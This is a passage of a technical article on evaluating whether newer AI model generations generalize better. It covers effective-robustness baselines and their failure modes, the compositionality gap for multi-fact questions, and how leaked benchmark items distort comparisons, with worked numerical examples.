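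A later study explains some of the inconsistency. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted a line to 78 models trained only on ImageNet and tested 55 that had first been trained on other data. None of the 55 beat the line by more than 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, although the largest had a billion parameters and had been trained on 2 billion captioned images. On sketches of the same objects, some of them beat the line by a lot.

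Their explanation is that pretraining helps when the shifted test contains something missing from the standard training data, such as night scenes for a model trained on daytime photographs. It doesn't help with misleading patterns in the training data. If most cats in the training pictures are indoors and most dogs outdoors, a model may learn to recognize the room instead of the animal. They tested this explanation with coloured tints. Pretrained models clearly beat the line when the test pictures had tints absent from training. The models had almost no advantage when the tint matched the object's category in training but not in the test.

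### Question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied the method to more than 350 language models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. Their standard test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the shifted score was an average over 15 other sets, including ones on news articles, Amazon reviews and film plots. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, and fitted the baseline to models fully fine-tuned on SQuAD, meaning that all their weights were updated by further training on its examples.

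Fine-tuned models of different designs lay on the same line, and model size was not strongly related to effective robustness. Two training methods intended to improve robustness made no noticeable difference. Models prompted with a few examples or none, without fine-tuning, lay well above the line. Fine-tuning GPT models on more examples, from 16 to 1,024, lowered their effective robustness.

The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model given examples in its prompt, but the two did about equally well on the other 15 test sets. The prompted model therefore had higher effective robustness because it scored lower on the standard test, and its relative robustness compared with the fine-tuned model was about zero. The same thing could happen between generations if a developer fine-tuned the old release, but not the new one, on the standard task. The new release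 would move above the line without answering any more unfamiliar questions correctly.

### Recent work on language models

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the basic idea of a baseline for language models, but none of the studies below fits a line to older commercial releases and then tests newer ones against it.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared losses instead of accuracies. For more than 6,000 model checkpoints, they plotted the loss on general text against the loss on the correct answers to common benchmarks. The points followed smooth curves, even on a benchmark where one of the models never did better than guessing. Changing the training text moved models to a different curve, and even removing duplicates from one body of text shifted the curve slightly. Model size, training settings and even switching from a transformer to Mamba, a very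 different architecture, had little effect.

The study had no matched pairs of standard and shifted tests, and the models trained for it were small, at about 420 million parameters. But as in the image results, data mattered most. If a release lies above its predecessors' line, new training text may be the reason.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested whether models answer consistently when the wording, examples or settings change. They gave nine open models questions from six datasets, each in 24 variants, and counted a model as consistent on a question only if all 24 answers agreed. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and they conclude that researchers could spend less effort on measuring robustness separately.

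Their data don't justify that conclusion when comparing generations. The datasets range from film reviews to graduate-level science, so much of the fit may arise because models answer easy tests more consistently than hard ones. Within one dataset, models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. Consistency also differs from shifted accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer 24 times.

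*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that among larger models, the more accurate ones answered paraphrased questions more consistently (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models, the more accurate ones were less consistent (−0.51). A line fitted to small models would therefore poorly predict the consistency of large ones.

A model may be above the line on one shifted test and below it on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's OPT models and the OLMo 2 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tracked them on seven shifted tests during training. For each test, they predicted the shifted score from the standard score and kept the difference, the same idea as effective robustness. For some pairs of tests, the differences rose and fell together in one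 model but moved in opposite directions in another. The study compared stages of single training runs, not releases, and most tuning sets had 128 examples or fewer. Even so, its results are a good reason to fit a separate line for each shifted test and report every result, because an average could hide a decline.

### Choosing reference models for a comparison of generations

To find out whether newer models generalize better, testers should fit the line to older releases only and then compare the newer ones with it. Including the newer models in the fit pulls the line towards them and hides some of the change. Suppose ten older releases have an odds ratio of 2.25 and ten newer ones have 1.75. A newer model that scores 90% on the standard test scores 83.7% on the shifted one. The line fitted to the older releases predicts 80.0%, so the model's effective robustness is 3.7 points. A line with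 the same slope fitted to all 20 models predicts 81.9%, which reduces the effective robustness to 1.8 points.

Testers should choose the cutoff date before looking at the newer scores, since a date chosen afterward can make almost any release look exceptional. The older group should include several developers and model sizes, and every model should take both tests under the same conditions. Testers should also check whether the older releases fall on a single line. If one developer's models always lie 3 points above the rest, a new release from that developer with an effective robustness of 3 points only matches its predecessors.

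Singh and colleagues excluded CLIP, a model trained on about 400 million captioned pictures, from their reference group because it was unclear which tests counted as familiar to it. Most commercial language models have the same problem, and excluding them all would leave hardly any reference models. A line through older commercial releases is still useful, but it shows what developers had achieved by a certain date using varied data and methods, rather than what ordinary training achieves. Leaks can also distort the comparison, because a model that has seen the standard test's answers gets a higher expected score and falls below the line. ConStat uses a similar curve to detect leaked tests from this effect.

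New flagship models often score higher on the standard test than any older release, which leaves no older models to compare them with at the same accuracy. Smaller models from the new generation can help, because their scores overlap with those of older, larger ones. In Xu and colleagues' results, Gemma 2 27B scored 62.0% on the original problems and 34.4% on the hardest variant. The 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 scored 48.9% and 66.3% on the originals, on either side of Gemma 2's score. A line through those two on logit axes gives 44.7% on the hardest variant for a Gemma 3 model with Gemma 2's standard accuracy, about 10 points above Gemma 2's actual score. Two models are too few for a dependable line, but this comparison avoids extrapolating to accuracies that no older model has reached.

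## When the predicted accuracy cannot be trusted

Effective robustness depends on a prediction, so a mistake in the prediction can look like a change in generalization. Suppose the baseline predicts that a new release will score 80% on the shifted test, but older models with the same standard accuracy would have scored 84%. If the new release also scores 84%, it seems to be 4 points better than expected, although it generalizes no better than the older models.

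### Shifts with a weak relation

The clearest example is Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task on which models with equal standard accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on shifted data. A line fitted to those points might predict 75%. A new model that scored 90% would be 15 points above the line, but some of the old models would be too.

Miller and colleagues looked for the cause of the scatter. It remained when they averaged each design over ten training runs, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't reduce it. Training on heavily altered copies of the images reduced the scatter but didn't eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suspect that images from one slide or hospital are so alike that the test contains less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated images would. The scatter grew when they imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building tests from altered copies of a few pictures.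 Repetition in the training set had a much smaller effect.

Two shifts that sound alike can also differ in how well a line predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to the CIFAR-10 test pictures, standard accuracy explained only 44% of the variation in shifted accuracy. When they gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the pictures, the figure rose to 93%.

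### Curved relations

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several image datasets. About 90% of the training pictures came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group, while the shifted test had equal numbers of both. In three datasets, the group was a misleading clue to the right answer, like the room in the earlier example of cats and dogs. The relation between majority and minority accuracy was curved on these datasets, even on probit axes. On three datasets without such a clue, probit axes made it straight. When the team strengthened only the misleading clue, keeping the number of pictures and the size of each group fixed, the curve bent more.

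In some ranges, accuracy on the minority fell as accuracy on the majority rose. Suppose an older model gets 90% of the majority and 50% of the minority right, and its successor gets 95% and 45%. Standard accuracy rises from 86% to 90%, but shifted accuracy stays at 70%. A rising baseline line would predict higher shifted accuracy, so the successor would seem to generalize worse than expected, even if every model with 90% standard accuracy also had 70% shifted accuracy.

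Liang and colleagues warn that linear predictions may systematically overestimate shifted accuracy in such cases. Their direct evidence comes from a related method, which estimates shifted accuracy from how often pairs of models agree. Those estimates were too high because models that relied on the same misleading clue agreed on wrong answers.

*Contextures* (2025) argues that changes in the mix of familiar groups are the only shift worth studying in models pretrained on vast datasets, because those datasets are very unlikely to lack anything that appears in a test. If that's right, curvature could matter for current models. But Liang and colleagues trained image classifiers on mixtures they controlled, and it's unclear whether the scores of commercial language models curve in the same way.

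### A good fit can have an ordinary cause

The item-difficulty model that Recht and colleagues proposed produces a perfect line on probit axes, but a near-perfect line doesn't show that the model is true. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives an approximate line from two weaker assumptions. The first is that a more accurate classifier gets nearly every item right that a less accurate one does, and the second is that the shift changes the share of each kind of item only moderately.

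For example, suppose three models have standard accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each solves everything the weaker ones solve. The second model solves an extra 10% of the items, and the third solves another 10%. If the shift changes each of these shares by at most a fifth, each share is between 8% and 12% on the shifted test. The second model's shifted score is then within 2 points of a straight line between the other two.

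The line can mispredict accuracy under a shift if the models make unrelated mistakes. Mania and Sra constructed a case with the same standard accuracies and a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and its replication. The models scored 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% on the shifted data, which puts the middle model 16 points below the line.

ImageNet models make similar mistakes. For any two of 66 models, the weaker one was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the pictures, and usually on less than 5%. A line on probit axes explained 99.8% of the variation in the models' replication scores, but two straight segments on ordinary axes explained 99.7%. The close fit is therefore weak evidence of which curve is correct, and it does not guarantee an accurate prediction for a new model that makes different mistakes or was trained on different data.

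### Mixing in guesses

Miller and colleagues also show that no single transformation can put every family of models on a straight line. Take a model that scores s on the standard test and t on the shifted one. Let it answer a random share p of the questions and guess among C options on the rest. Its scores become

standard: p · s + (1 − p) / C

shifted: p · t + (1 − p) / C

As p falls from 1 to 0, the two scores, plotted as ordinary percentages, move in a straight line towards the score from pure guessing. On probit or logit axes, that path is generally curved. Separately trained models, by contrast, often form a straight line only on those axes.

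In the earlier worked example, a model on the baseline scored 95% on the standard test and 89.4% on the shifted one. If the tests have 1,000 categories and the model guesses on half the questions, its scores fall to about 48% and 45%. The baseline predicts only 29% on the shifted test for a model that scores 48% on the standard one, so the model's effective robustness is 16 points, even though guessing has made it much less accurate on both tests.

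In released models, refusals and cut-off answers can have the same effect if they are equally common on both tests. Testers can detect the problem by checking relative robustness, which reflects the fall in shifted accuracy from 89% to 45%. They should also count unanswered questions separately.

### Which test is the standard one

The baseline method assumes that the standard test is equally familiar to every model. Suppose an old model scores 80% on test A and 70% on test B, a new one scores 70% on A and 80% on B, and both score 65% on the shifted test. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 5 if A is the standard test, but grows from 5 to 15 if B is.

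*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned pictures, using the ImageNet replication as the shifted test. The YFCC models seemed to generalize better when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models mostly seemed better when the standard test was made from YFCC pictures. In each case, the models that seemed better had been trained on data less like the standard test, so they scored lower on it and had a lower predicted accuracy on the shifted test.

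Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both standard tests at once:

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ · logit(s₁) + w₂ · logit(s₂) + b

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard accuracies. Fitting this plane to models trained on one dataset, the other or a mixture determines w₁, w₂ and b. The table shows average effective robustness over four shifted tests, including sketches and unusual photographs of objects. LAION is another collection of captioned pictures.

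| Models | ImageNet as the only standard test | Two standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| Trained on LAION | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| Downloaded models trained on LAION, not used in the fit | 22.59 points | 1.30 points |

This is good evidence that much of the apparent advantage depended on the choice of standard test, but it doesn't prove that training on LAION has no benefit. One can infer a lot about a model's training data from its two standard scores, so the plane's predictions could already include a real advantage of one dataset. The plane also makes large errors on some tests. On artistic renditions of objects, the downloaded LAION models still scored 7.5 points above the prediction.

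### What the data did for CLIP

The models in that comparison use the training method of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with their captions. OpenAI's original CLIP models lost only 6 points on the ImageNet replication, compared with 12 for most earlier models. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible reasons for this smaller drop in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022): the amount of training data, the kind of data, the training captions, the text prompts used in testing and the formula that training minimizes.

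To separate the effect of captions from that of the pictures, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. Models trained on these pictures and captions with CLIP's method stayed roughly on the line of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, so captions alone didn't make models more robust. Earlier experiments had ruled out the amount of data as the cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse pictures were the main cause, and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

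Their conclusion is compatible with Shi and colleagues'. Training on different data can produce a smaller drop in accuracy from ImageNet to its replication, which is useful to someone who relies on ImageNet scores. Whether the smaller drop also shows better generalization depends on how much both tests differed from the model's training data.

### When nobody outside knows the training data

The method with two standard tests requires full knowledge of each model's training data, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Outsiders don't have that knowledge for most leading commercial models, so they can't know which test is standard for a given release or whether the shifted test is still unfamiliar to the model.

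A test can become familiar to models even if its items stay the same. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this happened to the damaged ImageNet pictures of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Pictures scraped from the web already include blur and compression damage, so high scores may come from better generalization or from training on similar damage. They designed six new distortions that should be unfamiliar even to models trained on web pictures. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on these distortions, which is stronger evidence of generalization than high scores on the old test.

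Language models are trained in several stages, and *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each. A type of puzzle that is common in the web text used for pretraining but absent from the fine-tuning examples would be out-of-distribution only for fine-tuning. Testers need to say which stage they mean, but according to the paper, outsiders often can't inspect the pretraining data.

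Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process pictures and text, checks its pictures against the training data of open models. It estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of these models have an overlap of 5% or less, and uses this as a premise for judging closed models. That works only if closed developers used similar data.
- *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) starts with a small model trained from scratch on computer-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors. Adding typing errors then creates a shift that is almost certainly new to the model. This is a clean way to study a training method, but it can't reveal what a commercial release has seen.
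- Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, looked inside picture models for signs of robustness. Many robust models had a few internal values far larger than the rest, and none of the non-robust ones did. The check requires access to a model's internals, and they tried it only on shifts from ImageNet.

For commercial language models, the most practical approach is to calculate the result with each of several plausible standard tests from different sources. If a new release is above the line with one test and below it with another, the data don't support a claim in either direction.

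### Beyond the most accurate reference model

When a new flagship model outscores every reference model on the standard test, predicting its accuracy means extending the fitted line beyond the data. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) points out that when a relation is curved, the slope of a fitted line depends on which part of the range has the most weight. A line fitted mostly to weak models may therefore have the wrong slope for strong ones.

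Suppose two older models score 60% and 80% on the standard test and 40% and 64% on the shifted test. A straight line through these two points on each of three scales gives the following predictions.

| Standard accuracy | Ordinary percentages | Probit | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| 97% | 84.4% | 92.5% | 93.5% |

For accuracies between those of the two models, the three scales give predictions within about a point of each other, so even a good set of reference models might not show which scale is right. At 97% accuracy on the original test, the predictions differ by 9 points. A new model with that accuracy that scores 90% on the shifted test would be 5.6 points above one scale's prediction, and 2.5 and 3.5 points below the other two.

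### Checking the line

Testers should first check how far, in percentage points, the reference models typically lie from the line. R² can be high just because the models cover a wide range of accuracy. In one of Shi and colleagues' fits with a single standard test, R² was 0.981, but the predictions were off by 2.2 points on average. An effective robustness of 2 or 3 points would mean little with that fit.

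A good check on extrapolation is to fit the line to the weaker older releases and predict the accuracy of the strongest older ones. If those predictions miss by 5 points, a 3-point difference between actual and predicted accuracy for an even stronger new model is weak evidence that the gap has changed. Testers should also try fitting a curve or two straight segments and check whether the new model stays on the same side of the fit.

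Comparing mistakes can show whether the new model resembles the reference models. If the new model often fails standard items that weaker models solve, and this rarely happens among the reference models, Mania and Sra's reason for expecting the new model to fall near the line no longer applies.

If the line fails these checks, testers can still report both accuracies, the absolute gap, and the odds ratio, and say whether the newer model fails less often on the shifted test. To find out whether it generalizes better, they can compare the shifted-test scores of an older and a newer model that have nearly equal accuracy on each plausible standard test. The newer model in this pair could be a smaller one from the new generation. If no such pair exists, testers can't use the scores to separate better generalization from the effect of higher standard accuracy.

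## Counting failures only where the component questions are answered correctly

When no trustworthy baseline exists, testers can still separate missing knowledge from a failure to use it, provided the shifted test consists of questions that combine facts. One example is the earlier question about the birth year of John Boyne, which identifies him only as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*. The tester asks for each fact separately, keeps the questions for which the model gets both facts right, and counts how many of the combined questions it still gets wrong. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the result in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*:

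compositionality gap = (both facts right, combined question wrong) / (both facts right)

Subtracting one test score from another can't replace this count, because test scores don't show which questions a model got right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 first facts, 80 of 100 second facts and 48 of 100 combined questions right, a drop of 32 points. If the first and second facts it misses belong to the same 20 combined questions, it gets both facts right for 80 questions. If they belong to different questions, it gets both right for only 60. The compositionality gap is 40% in the first case and 20% in the second, assuming the model gets both facts right wherever it gets the combined question right.

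Papers don't always use the same formula. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, describe the compositionality gap as the drop in accuracy from single facts to combined questions. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, divide the number of combined questions a model got wrong despite knowing both facts by the number of all combined questions it got wrong. That ratio can rise while the compositionality gap falls. Suppose an old model knows both facts for 60 of 100 questions, fails 12 of those 60, and fails 40 of the 100 combined questions. Its successor knows both facts for 90, fails 9 of those 90, and fails 15 of the 100. The compositionality gap halves from 20% (12 of 60) to 10% (9 of 90), but the share of failures that occur despite knowing both facts doubles from 30% (12 of 40) to 60% (9 of 15).

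### Results for larger models and reasoning models

Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on ordinary questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the gap did not shrink as the models got larger. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that it persisted up to 175 billion parameters. Later work cited in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) may explain why. Larger models showed clearer internal signs of finding the linking fact, such as John Boyne's name, but their performance on the second step hardly changed.

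Khandelwal and Pavlick found that size did help in the newer Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families, but with diminishing returns. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters did no better than the version with 70 billion.

These results don't contradict the GPT-3 finding, because the tests were very different. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared the models on four tasks with 100 examples each, and only two of the tasks involved the kind of facts that Press and colleagues used. The other two were giving a word's opposite in Spanish, and adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. The models also had to infer the question from ten worked examples. Given the input "Mount Rainier National Park", for example, a model had to work out that the answer should be the capital of the park's country.

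That format seems to account for part of the gap. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply with size and reasoning, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much nearer to closing it. Testing whether size helps newer model families more than it helped GPT-3 would require giving both the same questions.

Even small changes in wording can change which combined questions a model answers correctly. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 questions that each combined two facts. Qwen3-1.7B answered every component question correctly, but its gap was 40% with one phrasing of the combined question and 30% with another. Gemma-3-1B also answered every component question correctly. It got 11 combined questions right with each phrasing, but only 9 of those were right with both. Models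 often gave the intermediate answer instead of the final one, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

Reasoning models also had smaller gaps in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests, perhaps because they could write down the linking fact. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of written reasoning within a single model by giving Qwen3-8B questions about historical dates with its reasoning mode off, then on. With reasoning on, it correctly answered 23 of 32 combined questions that it had failed with it off.

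### When the newer model knows more facts

Each model's compositionality gap is measured only on the compositional questions whose component questions that model answers correctly. A newer model usually answers more component questions correctly, so its gap is measured on more compositional questions, and the added ones may be harder. For example, if an old model answers both component questions correctly for 40 compositional questions, and its successor does so for those 40 and another 40, the old model's gap is measured on 40 questions and the successor's on 80.

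| Questions | Failed by the old model | Failed by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 whose facts both models know | 16 (40%) | 6 (15%) |
| 40 whose facts only the new model knows | not counted | 26 (65%) |
| All whose facts the model knows | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |

The gap is 40% for both models, although the new one fails far fewer of the questions they share. The added questions probably involve more obscure facts, which the new model may have learned less thoroughly.

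Conversely, the gap can shrink without any improvement on the shared questions. If the new model had still failed 16 of the original 40 questions but only 4 of the added ones, its gap would have fallen to 25%. This could happen if a developer added a lot of training text about well-known subjects that the old model had missed.

Testers who claim that newer models are better at combining facts should report the gap on the shared questions, because both models then face the same task. The gap on the full set suits someone who wants to know how far to trust a release on questions whose facts it knows, because it reflects the new model's weaker grasp of obscure facts. Someone who only wants correct answers needs the accuracy on all combined questions. If neither model ever answers a combined question without knowing both facts, the number of correct answers doubles from 24 to 48.

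A drawback of the shared set is that the weakest model limits which questions it can include. If the oldest of five generations answers both component questions correctly for only 12 of 100 questions, a set shared by all five has at most 12 questions, mostly about famous people and places. Comparing only consecutive generations keeps more questions, but each comparison then uses a different set, so the results don't form a single trend.

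Khandelwal and Pavlick calculated each model's percentage using only the questions whose components that model answered correctly. The fall from 72% to 39% in Llama 3 could therefore understate or overstate how much better the larger models are at combining the same facts. A change in the mix of tasks could also affect a pooled result, since a single model's gap varied widely between tasks. The data and code are public, so others could recalculate the gaps on the questions the models have in common.

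### One correct answer does not show stable knowledge

Asking for each fact only once can also mislead, since a model may answer correctly now and fail the next time. Suppose a model recalls any given fact 70% of the time, each attempt is independent, and it never makes a mistake in combining facts. When asked for the two facts behind each combined question, it gets both right for 49% of the questions. But it has to recall both facts again to answer the combined question, so it fails 51% of those, which is its compositionality gap. A successor that recalls each fact 95% of the time has a gap of only about 10%, although both models combine facts perfectly.

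Yu and colleagues therefore used a stricter check, which required a model to give consistent, correct answers to several wordings of every fact and to answer each component question correctly by itself. In the example, if the model recalls each fact 70% of the time and the wordings count as independent attempts, it would answer all four wordings of both facts correctly only about 6% of the time.

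The stricter check removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed the ordinary one, and the overall failure rates fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unstable knowledge had inflated the gap, but most of the failures remained. When the team examined 251 of the remaining failures, 28% were scoring or formatting problems in answers whose reasoning was largely correct, rather than failures to combine facts.

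Three models with similarly stable knowledge answered 88% to 90% of the questions about single facts correctly, but they differed widely on combined questions about two events. Qwen3-8B failed none, Qwen2.5-7B failed 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%. The two Qwen models belong to successive generations, but they differ slightly in size and few of their questions passed the check. The apparent improvement is from three failures in 25 questions to none in 17, and the two sets may not contain the same questions.

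A strict check of the component questions usually removes more questions for the older model, so testers should apply it to both models before choosing the shared set. Otherwise the set will contain questions whose components the older model answered correctly by luck, and these will make its gap look too large.

### Right answers reached by a shortcut

Shortcuts make the measured compositionality gap too small. A model asked where Barack Obama's wife was born might answer "Chicago" because it associates Obama with that city, without first identifying Michelle Obama. That answer counts as correct even though the model hasn't combined any facts. If a model combines the facts for half of 80 questions and gets 10 of the others right by association, its measured gap is 37.5% instead of 50%.

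Meng and colleagues looked for correct answers of this kind by giving Gemma 3 27B two documents and a question that required both. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the other says she became chief of protocol. When both documents and the question were in English, the model failed to identify the person or thing linking the two documents in about 10% of the cases where its final answer was correct. The figure was higher when at least one document was in a different language from the question, up to about a third for questions in Chinese.

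The model apparently used the linking information to reach these answers, even though it couldn't state that information when asked. The team had already removed questions that models could answer with either document missing, and the document with the linking fact contributed at least a third of the measured influence on the answer. Adding other documents on similar topics also made the model much less accurate on these questions. A wrong answer to a component question therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, and the compositionality gap leaves out some questions that it arguably should include.

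Khandelwal and Pavlick found something similar inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the model correctly gave the opposite of a word in Spanish, its internal values usually showed the English opposite first. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name. The model may have learned to go straight from film to year, though their method can't detect every internal step.

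Testers can reduce the problem by removing questions that a model can answer from half the information. For the Obama question, they could ask the model to name a city connected with Barack Obama, and drop the question if the answer is Chicago. They should apply the same exclusions to every generation.

Invented facts offer a cleaner test because a model can't have memorized the combined answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the single facts and could usually name the birthplace of Russ's spouse if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. They could answer without writing out the steps when the two facts appeared in the same training document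 or prompt. Success on questions about real people may therefore depend on documents that mention both facts, and a newer model's training data often contains more of them.

### What the models saw combined in training

Karmim and colleagues found further evidence that two models can recall the same facts equally well but not be equally able to combine them. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. The training text gave only single facts about one group of people, but for the other group it also included statements that combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend.

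Without any combined statements, the models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts and almost none that required two. Adding combined statements in nine different formats raised accuracy to as much as 76% on new two-fact questions about people in the first group, but accuracy for the second group never rose above 2%. The statements also had to leave the linking person unnamed, as the test questions did, because statements that named that person did not help on their own.

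If commercial models behave similarly, a newer release may have a smaller gap because its training text combined more of the tested facts, yet do no better on facts that the text never combined. However, the models in this study had at most 774 million parameters and had to answer without writing out any steps. The study also does not establish whether related facts that occur together naturally in long documents have the same effect as statements that combine them.

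The position of the unfamiliar fact also seems to matter. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language. Here the second fact, Python's creator, is well known and has probably appeared in many combinations. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models could combine the facts in a chain when the last fact had already ended another chain in training.

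For releases that allow fine-tuning, testers could teach each generation the same invented facts, then ask questions that combine an invented first fact with a real second fact that every generation knows. An improvement on these questions can't come from memorized answers. But it would only show that newer models are better at combining new information with familiar facts, and a test of combining two unfamiliar facts could still show a different trend.

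## Test material that leaks into later training data

Invented facts are new to every model until someone publishes them. Later models may then train on them, as they may train on the items of any public test. Models trained before publication don't have this advantage, so leaked items can make a newer generation look better than it is.

The effect on the gap depends on which test leaks. For example, a model might score 80% on the standard test and 64% on the shifted test. Suppose its successor is no better, except that a random 20% of the items on one or both tests were in its training data, and it always solves those.

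| Leaked items | Standard test | Shifted test | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 64% | 16 points | 0 |
| 20% of the shifted test | 80% | 71.2% | 8.8 points | +7.2 points |
| 20% of the standard test | 84% | 64% | 20 points | −6.0 points |
| 20% of both tests | 84% | 71.2% | 12.8 points | +1.2 points |

The last column uses the baseline from the earlier worked example, where a model's expected shifted odds are its standard odds divided by 2.25.

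A leaked item raises a score only if the model would otherwise have failed it. This model fails 36% of the shifted items but only 20% of the standard ones, so the same leak adds 7.2 points to the shifted score and 4 to the standard score, and the gap narrows even though both tests leak equally. The error ratio stays at 1.8 because the leak removes a fifth of the errors on each test.

Standard tests are usually older than their shifted counterparts, so they tend to leak first. A generation trained after only the standard test had leaked would have a gap of 20 points, and one trained after both had leaked would have a gap of 12.8. The gap would seem to shrink by more than a third, even though the two generations are equally good at unfamiliar problems.

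### How test items reach the training data

The simplest way for test material to leak is for a copy of the test itself to end up in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs for models to fix, draws on public code repositories that many developers train on. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original bug fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks.

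Keeping the official copy of a benchmark out of training data is not enough, because its items also appear elsewhere. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that people quickly copy new benchmarks into other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. Test material can also arrive through distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Synthetic training data carries a similar risk, because a model that has seen a test may produce new versions of its items when a developer asks it to write practice problems.

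Training data can even give away an answer without containing the test item in any form. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a private genetics test based on published case reports. The questions haven't leaked, but a model trained on the reports can recall the answers. Similarly, a question about which gene causes a disease tests recall instead of prediction once the training data includes the discovery.

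### Semantic duplicates in an open model's training data

Developers usually filter out test items by searching for matching strings, which misses restated items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for restated items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish that data. They call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For instance, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data included a different program that does the same job.

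The team searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from the later training stages. A model first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, the team took 100 candidates per dataset from the closest 0.1% of texts. Gemini 3 Flash flagged duplicates among the candidates, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those it flagged.

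Every MBPP exercise and 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate. None of the standard filters tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues treat these figures as minimums, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed up to 30% of one kind of duplicate. But the figures could also be too high, because a single false match is enough to count a problem as affected. If 1.4% of unrelated candidates had passed both checks, about three quarters of the CodeForces problems would have had a false match among 100 candidates. The MBPP result is more reliable, because about 40% of the close candidates were duplicates.

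The team trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves. Exact copies and new stories with the same underlying logic had similar effects. Training on similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed accuracy.

The team interprets this as shallow generalization, meaning that the model got better at the benchmark's type of problem but not at related tests. The evidence that it didn't improve on related tests is weak. Scores on another set of mysteries stayed at about 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement. Some of the gain on the benchmark may also come from imitating Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote reasoning included in the training examples.

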